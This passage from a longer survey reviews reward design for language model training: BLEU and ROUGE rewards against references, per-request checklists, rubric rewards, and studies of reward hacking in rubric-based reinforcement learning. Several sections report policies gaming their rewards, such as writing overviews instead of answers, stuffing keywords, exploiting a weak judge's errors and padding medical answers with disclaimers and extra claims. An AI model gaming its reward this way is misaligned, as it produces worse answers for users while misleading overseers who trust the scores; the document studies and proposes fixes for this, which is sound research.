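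The lead is small, and VeriScore has faults as a measure. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, both versions named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022, and gave different birth dates. The BLEU version added that Tanaka had lived through two world wars and the Great Depression. VeriScore counted these facts in its favour because it checks whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question. It also gave opposite verdicts on two slightly different wordings of the same claim in the reward model version's answer.

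### How preferences enter through the references

In the 2020 summary experiments, ROUGE predicted labellers' choices only 50% to 58% of the time. ROUGE-L agreed with Chatbot Arena users about as well as BLEU did, so BLEU's 74% does not mean that it is a much better formula. Two things besides the formula had also changed between the experiments.

First, the comparisons were easier. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from different models, which often differ clearly in quality, whereas the 2020 test paired summaries from the same model. Second, the references were much better. The best references for BLEU came from leading chatbots, while ROUGE used summaries that Reddit users had written hastily.

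Developers had already trained those chatbots on human preferences, which made them more likely to give answers people favour. Each reference is one sample from such a chatbot, so an answer that shares many phrases with several references is probably close to what the chatbot would write, and so to what people preferred. BLEU therefore passes on some of what the chatbots learned about preferences, although the formula contains no information about them.

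Chang's group paid $237 for 50,000 references from Claude, far less than 50,000 human judgements would cost. But Anthropic had already paid for the preference data that shaped those answers. A developer who uses BLEU can avoid training a new reward model, but this does not show that good chatbots can be built without any human preferences.

The argument fits the human-written references less well. People wrote them with some idea of a good answer but didn't need to compare two answers to do so. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the mixed Tulu 3 references gave better results (45.3) than references from OpenAI's o4-mini (42.9) or Claude (42.4). Preference-trained models are therefore a convenient source of good references but not the only one. The study did not include a more direct test, which would use references from a strong model with no preference training.

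### Weaker references

Training on word overlap can make a model worse when the references are poor. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models using GRPO with ROUGE-L as the reward. Their references came from Reddit, web documents and an older OpenAI model. GPT-4's average rating of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.21 to 2.62. Training with an ordinary reward model instead raised the ratings to 3.99 and 3.79.

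The references were still useful, however. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on 19,000 human and model ratings to judge an answer against a reference. With the same references, this network raised the larger model's score to 3.98. A learned comparison could ignore differences in wording that ROUGE penalised.

A strong model's answers can also be unsuitable as references. In the BLEU study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.3 before training, 34.6 after training with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as references, and 41.9 with answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training. The brevity penalty would then have pushed it towards longer answers regardless of their content, which may partly explain the poor result.

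### Results from 2026

Two later studies found word overlap weaker than a learned score even when the references were good. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) bought 60,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3 for about $40. They first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate these answers, then used different scores to choose pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the imitation model had a length-corrected win rate of 53.9%. DPO raised this to 56.4% when ROUGE, a word-overlap score, chose the pairs, and to 73.9% when a reward model chose them. On Arena-Hard, the results were 52.1% with ROUGE and 58.6% with the reward model.

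The references were still valuable with a better judge than BLEU. When the Llama model judged its own answers, it reached 73.1% on AlpacaEval with the reference in view, about the same as with the reward model, and 67.5% without the reference.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the BLEU experiment itself with 10,000 prompts and references from GPT-4o mini. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on five benchmarks, which differ from those in the original study:

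| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 12.6 |
| BLEU | 31.6 |
| Imitation of the references | 36.3 |
| Reward model | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 39.8 |

BLEU again did far better than random rewards but trailed the reward model by 5.7 points, compared with 1.3 in the original study. Jiang's group used a newer reward model and sampled the prompts at random instead of choosing the hardest. The original study had also found BLEU worked less well on random prompts.

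### Longer training

Chang and colleagues trained for a single pass and acknowledge not exploring longer training. When they increased the training set from 1,000 hard prompts to 5,000, the larger Qwen model's score fell from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. The extra prompts were also easier, so this is only a hint that BLEU's benefit runs out sooner.

There are reasons to expect that it would. The reference itself gets the highest BLEU score, so perfect optimisation on the training prompts would at least produce real answers, unlike the garbled summaries that scored well with the 2020 reward model. But on a new prompt the policy has no reference to copy. It can only learn patterns that usually increase overlap, such as a typical length, format and choice of phrase. Once all eight answers in a group follow those patterns, the remaining differences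 in BLEU come mostly from chance differences in wording. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, these chance differences then count as much as real differences did earlier.

*Med-U1* (2025) reports "catastrophic training collapse" with BLEU as the reward for open-ended medical tasks, once the model stopped finding higher-scoring answers. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reports a milder problem, in which training on one overlap formula usually lowered the scores on others. Training on BLEU gave the best average there, but all the measures compared text with references, so the result is weak evidence of what listeners would prefer.

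The last row of the table above shows that a formula can make better use of references than BLEU does. Jiang and colleagues had a language model pick out the key points of each reference and a few important words for each point, about 15% of the text. During training, a program scored each answer by how many of these keywords it contained in the right order, and other short programs checked features such as length and formatting. When the score ignored order and only counted the keywords present, the average for a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the model padded its answers with as many keywords as possible.

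## Checklists written for each request against reward models (2025)

The keywords in the experiment by Jiang's group came from reference answers, so every prompt needed a reference answer. A checklist can come from the request alone. If a user asks for a friendly 40-word note that names a cat, a program can count the words and a language model can judge whether the note sounds friendly.

Earlier systems used one list for every prompt, such as the ten qualities in Self-Refine or the five-point scale in self-rewarding language models. These lists cover qualities common to good answers, such as relevance and clarity, but not the requirements of a particular request, such as a word limit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers moved from a single overall judgement to separate criteria, and then to criteria generated for each request.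 Experts can write such criteria, but this takes a lot of work. For HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. At that rate, a training set of 130,000 requests would need about 1.26 million criteria, so researchers have language models write them.

### From a request to a checklist

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used the checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the checklists and judged the answers. The method needs no human comparisons or reference answers.

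The simplest way to write a checklist is to ask a model to turn the request into yes-or-no questions, but these may do little more than repeat the request. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer the request first. The large model read these answers, which varied in quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and weighted each item from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted every acceptable answer, and no other, to meet the whole list.

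The researchers compared both kinds of checklist for 50 requests and preferred the kind based on drafts 56% of the time and the direct kind 38%. The two kinds differed most in how well each item kept to a single point. Training on the checklists based on drafts also gave better results on FollowBench, a test of detailed instructions (75.3 against 72.8), but not on InFoBench, a similar test.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes hacked the checklist by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. An overview of a story, for example, can mention every character and event the user asked for without telling the story. To prevent this, the researchers added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The item requires the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. They give no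 figures for how well this worked.

### Scoring one pair of answers

Suppose a user asks for a note of at most 40 words thanking a neighbour for feeding a cat called Biscuit. The policy writes two friendly answers that both name the cat, but answer A has 34 words and answer B has 58.

The judge marks each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the average becomes its mark. If simple code can settle an item exactly, the large model also writes a program for it. The program's result counts as 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the item's final mark is the average of that result and the judge's mark. When writing programs, the model is prompted to leave doubtful items to a reliable human expert, but there is no such expert, and the judge alone marks those items.

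With invented marks, the calculation looks like this:

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the note thank the neighbour for feeding the cat? | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Does it contain the name "Biscuit"? | 90 | (96 + 100) / 2 = 98 | (96 + 100) / 2 = 98 |
| Does it have at most 40 words? | 80 | (70 + 100) / 2 = 85 | (60 + 0) / 2 = 30 |
| Universal item: is it direct, and in a suitable tone? | 100 | 90 | 80 |

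The final score is the weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

A scores (9,200 + 8,820 + 6,800 + 9,000) / 370 = 91.4, and B scores 77.9. With the judge's marks alone, A would score 87.7 and B 83.9. The programs widen A's lead from 3.8 points to 13.5, which is useful because language models are poor at counting.

Answer B breaks the word limit, so it is not acceptable by the checklist's definition, yet it still scores 78. In a weighted average, high scores on other requirements can offset a failed one. This does no harm here, because DPO uses only the order of the two scores and A scores higher.

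The researchers ranked all pairs by their largest difference on any single item, which is 55 points in this example, and trained on the top 40%. Ranking pairs by the difference in overall score worked about as well. Keeping only the top 10% made the results much worse, so training apparently also requires pairs whose responses are harder to tell apart.

### Results on five benchmarks

For comparison, Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same model on pairs chosen by four other scores. Two came from reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. The other two came from the 72-billion-parameter judge, used without checklists. One was a single mark for each answer's overall quality, again averaged over 25 attempts. The other, known as UltraFeedback, marked each answer on four fixed qualities: instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty.

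IFEval tests whether answers meet requirements such as format. The FollowBench figure is the share of answers that met every constraint, and the InFoBench figure is the share of requirements met. The figures for the two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, are win rates, and the AlpacaEval rate is corrected for length.

| Score used to choose pairs | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
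|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall mark | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved all five results. Two of the paper's reported averages do not match the individual scores, which average 76.4 for Skywork on IFEval and 70.1 for the four-quality judge on FollowBench. Neither difference affects this finding, because both methods still lowered the IFEval score with the recalculated averages.

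The comparison with the single overall score is the most informative because the same model judged in both cases. Adding checklists raised the result by 5 points on FollowBench and 8 on InFoBench, so the gain did not come just from using a large judge.

The title's claim about reward models holds only for some purposes. Skywork beat the checklists on both general benchmarks, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM and the four-quality judge also beat them. The checklists worked better for following detailed instructions. Three of the five benchmarks test this, and they score answers requirement by requirement, much as the training did. Even there, some gains were tiny, such as the rise from 72.5 to 72.6 on IFEval's strictest measure.

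The reward models may also have been at a disadvantage. They were built on Gemma and Llama models, while the policy was a Qwen model, and Malik's group found that such a mismatch can make a highly rated reward model nearly useless in PPO training. The study included no new reward model fitted to comparisons of answers to these requests. It also reports no human ratings of the trained models' answers.

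Checklists helped most with what FollowBench calls content constraints, such as asking the model to consider inflation when it answers a question about how economic data might affect interest rates. Training on checklists raised the share of requests with such constraints that were answered in full from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training on Skywork's scores lowered it to 52.8%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a checklist rewards attention to the whole request, whereas other scores may reward a good answer to part of it.

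The method worked less well on a version of Qwen without instruction training. Imitating the answers in WildChat brought that model to 55.8 on FollowBench, compared with 51.7 for checklist training, though checklist training did better on IFEval and Arena-Hard. The conference version of the paper reports that checklist training also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct.

### Worse at predicting preferences

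On RewardBench's preference pairs, the specialised reward models outscored the checklists in most categories. Skywork scored 98.1 on reasoning and 93.0 on safety, compared with 88.5 and 71.4 for the checklists. The checklists beat ArmoRM only on the harder chat questions, 80.7 to 76.8. For this test, the large model wrote the checklists without seeing any drafts, which may have made them weaker. A checklist drawn from a harmful request may well reward an answer for complying, which could explain the low safety score. The researchers do not offer the method as a substitute for safety training.

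One example from the paper suggests why the checklists were nevertheless useful in training. When a user asked for a sentence with the word "dense", the policy wrote two good sentences about forests. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the judge with a checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Training on Skywork's ranking would teach the policy to prefer the first sentence, even though the difference between the two hardly matters.

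In the other example, the user wanted a short greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The program for this checklist passed both, so code alone would have missed the problem. Two examples chosen by the researchers don't show how often either kind of score is wrong.

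Scoring took the most computing time, about 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training took about three. With 5 marks per item instead of 25, scoring took 40 hours, and the results were similar on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent on FollowBench.

### Rubrics drafted from reference answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics directly as the reward in GRPO, whereas the checklists served only to choose pairs for DPO. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. They used OpenAI models to write a rubric from each question and its reference answer, and to label each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 items.

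In the explicit version of the method, a judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is

reward = sum of weights of the items met / sum of all weights

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question in the dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and interprets them, but recommends all 780 units, would earn 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38. A safer answer that recommends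 150 units and explains the danger, but leaves out the arithmetic and the patient's data, would earn only slightly more, 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49.

In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark out of 10, so it can treat a dangerous dose as decisive. This version did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave a mark out of 10 without a rubric, it raised the trained model's score, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

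GPT-4o mini graded the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the larger gain there may reflect that model's biases. GPQA-Diamond is the more independent test because it has known answers.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
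|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference answer | 35.9% |

A judge using the best rubric scored 12 points higher than the judge alone. Showing the judge a reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. With a rubric written without a reference answer, the judge scored only 0.3 points higher than when it was shown the answer itself, although the paper calls the gap significant. Rubrics written by a model did about as well as those written by people when the model could consult a good answer.

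The exact weights mattered little. In another set of runs, rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% and full rubrics scored 37.2%. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%.

None of the methods in this study used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the results show that rubrics improve an LLM judge but don't show whether they outperform RLHF.

### What people still decide

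In both methods, language models write most of the criteria and apply them, while people write the procedure. Viswanathan's group wrote the prompts, the judge's marking scale and the universal item, and chose how to combine the marks and which pairs to keep. Gunjal's group also set the numerical weights. Anyone can read a checklist and remove a bad item, but few people will do this for all 130,000 checklists.

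In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out that using rubrics requires further decisions, such as what scale to use and what to do when a judge cannot assess an item. They also tested how accurately a model applies criteria written by people, by having Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each item of a grading rubric. It agreed with the human graders in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. An earlier study had reached 86.8% by training RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on the graders' decisions. So even when people write the criteria, training on human judgements can help a model apply them more accurately.

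Developers have adopted rubrics quickly. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that rubric-like criteria are used in training or data preparation. DeepSeek used rubrics for tasks whose results are hard to verify. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-playing data include creativity and consistency over long dialogues. These reports often give only partial details, so it is unclear how much rubrics contributed to the models' performance.

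Chen and colleagues describe rubric rewards for scientific work, tasks that combine text with images, and agents. They write that splitting instructions into checklist items "consistently outperforms scalar reward models", and cite Viswanathan's study as evidence. That study's results on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and RewardBench do not support such a broad claim.

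## Rubrics in medicine and science: higher scores, worse answers (2026)

A policy trained on a rubric can exploit both the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Gunjal, whose group had trained models on rubrics in 2025, is a co-author.

### Two training judges and an outside panel

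The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. The reward was the usual weighted share of rubric items met.

In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any difference between the judge's marks and the panel's therefore comes from how they apply the rubric, not from its content.

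Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the panel's majority on the untrained model's answers:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Items wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Items wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The panel can also be wrong. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, scored about 75. The weak judge was only about five points behind on these ordinary answers, but training made its mistakes matter far more.

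### The judge's mistakes

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's marks rose much less and then levelled off. To find out what the policy was learning, Mahmoud's group took the items that the judge had newly credited in the last 25 training steps and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. In medicine the share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one.

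The policy trained with the weak judge still improved overall. Its medical score, as marked by the panel, rose from 24.6% to 37.9%, then slipped to 36.0%. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, it rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The strong judge's policy peaked at 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. The weak judge's own marks did not show its policy's decline.

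The researchers used GPT-5.4 to diagnose 53,447 wrongly credited items. About a third had two requirements, and the answer met only one. In others, the judge had inferred a claim that the answer never made, or had accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the exact point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

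Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt, rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's marks (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of when the marks did, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

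In the same test, the untrained model scored 75% in medicine, as graded by the panel, when its prompt included the rubric. That was about twice the best score from training with the weak judge. The model could already produce most of the required content, but without the rubric it lacked the information about what to include.

### Judging with and without the rubric

To find faults the rubric didn't cover, the researchers compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The paper's table of counts gives 86.3% and 82.2% for the 432 prompts on which both methods produced a clear majority.

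Without the rubric, the panel rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges also had written criteria, which listed the five qualities and required them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That rule is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

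The effect was also much weaker on HealthBench's prompts. There, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a clear majority verdict, and the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02.

Answers still got worse with a strong training judge, but by less than with a weak one. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

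### Why the rubrics favour longer answers

Mahmoud's group sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they asked the judge to check. Items that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, had 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalise faults had 8.6%. The researchers attribute this to good content being easier to list than the ways an answer can go wrong. A rubric writer can name the facts an answer about blood volume in pregnancy should contain, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

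During training, the share of inclusion items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the items' weights, the first change added 13.4 points to the total score and the second subtracted 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every fault item, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer. It met 60.4% of the rubric items for disclaimers, up from 25.6%. On items for specific factual statements, which had about half of the total weight, it improved only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

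The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more inclusion items tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of inclusion items met. This suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers contained more claims.

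HealthBench's rubrics give faults 22.5% of the weight, so the smaller effect there fits the explanation. But all of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more weight on faults, which would test the explanation directly. They also ran each training set-up only once, and only language models marked the trained policies' answers.

### A larger fall in a second experiment

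*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found the same reversal with a newer policy, Qwen3-4B, and three training runs per method. It measured the medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which training did not use. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

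Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that message.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria, and no clinicians read these answers. It measured a 28-point fall in appropriateness, while a judge from the same model family as the training judge measured a fall of 8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more accurate, since on a separate set of answers it agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

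The effect also varied by field. On four general criteria, including relevance to the request and freedom from repetition, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges who compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. But in science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 99% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete and less focused, so the verdict depended on how much weight each judge gave to completeness.

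### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

Mahmoud's group blame rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up item scores, which lets a policy make up for missing the most important point by covering several easy ones.

The researchers demonstrated this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming something from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

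ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts the rubric items into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Suppose a group has three items worth 10 points each. In an ordinary sum, a policy that goes from never meeting one item to always meeting it gains 10 points, however it does on the other two. With all-or-nothing scoring, if it meets each of the other two 30% of the time, independently, the same improvement adds only 30 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on average. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the improvement adds 24.3. The policy therefore gains more from completing a group than from picking up easy items across several.

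| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus an item on staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same item | 35.3 | 43.1 |

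Changing how the items were combined helped even when their wording stayed the same, while shortening the answers hardly helped. The all-or-nothing rule was not essential, because a single mark for the whole rubric and a version with partial credit for each group both did as well as ProRubric. Gunjal's group had also got their best results from a single overall mark.

The last two rows also support Mahmoud's explanation. The added item covers whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the user. It recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 10.8 and the two together recovered 17.1. Some of the item's gain is unsurprising, because it largely overlaps with the physician criteria.

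None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. A model trained to imitate example answers from the RubricHub collection did better, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example had been chosen as the best of six answers by its rubric score. This selection optimizes the score much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, which may explain the result, but the quality of the example answers may also explain it. However, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test.

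### Dropping items at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's items at every training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining items, which keeps the comparison fair. A trick that satisfies one item earns nothing at steps where that item is removed.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on other benchmarks. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the rubric items dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4 points. The average over the last 200 steps was 7 points higher with items dropped. In medicine, the largest such gain was 3 points.

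Dropout therefore slows the decline without preventing it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than the average late in the dropout run. But finding that peak requires a trusted outside judge such as Claude, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Claude also used rubrics to mark the answers, so the results do not show whether dropout protects qualities those rubrics leave out.

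Similar items weaken the method. If three items are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant that removes near-duplicates as a group raised Claude's scores further at every model size.

### Searching for gaps before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a bad answer that earns full marks. A second model checks that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

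After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics gave the preferred answer the higher score in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step and 74.0% for the next best method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer. The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain did not come from listing more content for answers to include.

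Training with the rubrics on 2,000 real chat requests also raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%, while rubrics written in one step raised it to 30.2%. The study did not include medical training. The method can only repair faults that its own judge detects.

### Learning the criteria from comparisons

Comparisons can also reflect faults that nobody thought to list. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to train the rubric writer itself. Its system, Rubric-ARM, has two 8-billion-parameter models. One writes a rubric for each prompt, and the other uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers. When that choice matches the recorded preference, the model in training receives a reward of 1.

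Training both models at once would be unstable, because each would be adapting to a model that kept changing. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the judge and training the writer, keeping the other fixed each time. The result works like a reward model, but people can read the criteria behind each decision. They report an average gain of 4.7% on tests of reward models, and better policies when the system supplies the training signal.

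Criteria learned this way may not carry over to other subjects. In *Rubric Armor*'s tests, a judge using Rubric-ARM's rubrics picked the preferred answer 68.5% of the time, slightly less often than with rubrics from a model that had only been prompted. Rubric-ARM's rubrics did better on difficult chat questions (78.3% against 74.7%) but much worse on safety (74.1% against 89.9%). The comparison put Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage, because the prompted rubrics came from a different model and a standard judge replaced the one trained alongside Rubric-ARM's rubric writer.

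Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, kept the rubric and used a reward model to supply what it lacked. They sorted chat rubric items into five groups, including factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each group during training. The total score kept rising while the score on conciseness items steadily fell.

Their first repair gives every group equal influence, however many items it contains. The program compares the policy's answers to a prompt within each group, standardises the results, and averages them across groups. On Arena-Hard, this raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5. On HealthBench, it helped about as much as random dropout.

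Equal influence does not account for qualities that the rubric omits. To capture some of these, Xia and colleagues add the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that had led RewardBench 2, after removing the part that the rubric already predicts. For example, if a rubric has a single group whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's, an answer might be 1 standard deviation above average on the rubric and 1.5 above on the reward model. The rubric predicts 0.5 of that 1.5, which leaves 1.0. Dividing by √(1 − 0.5²) puts the remainder back on the standard scale and gives 1.15, which counts as an extra group.

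| Training reward | Arena-Hard, late in training |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric alone | 67.4 |
| Reward model alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric and reward model added together | 78.1 |
| Rubric groups and the remainder of the reward model's score | 79.6 |

The reward model alone beat the rubric by almost 10 points, and the best combination of the two added another 2.5. For general chat, learned preferences accounted for most of the improvement, and the rubric also helped.

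Xia's group tested the combination only on chat, because ready-made reward models for medicine and science are hard to find. Most users can choose between two chat replies, but building a medical reward model would require comparisons from clinicians, who can judge a dose or diagnosis and tell a sound answer from one that merely looks thorough.

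## Rules for checkable answers, a reward model for the rest: DeepSeek-R1 (2025)

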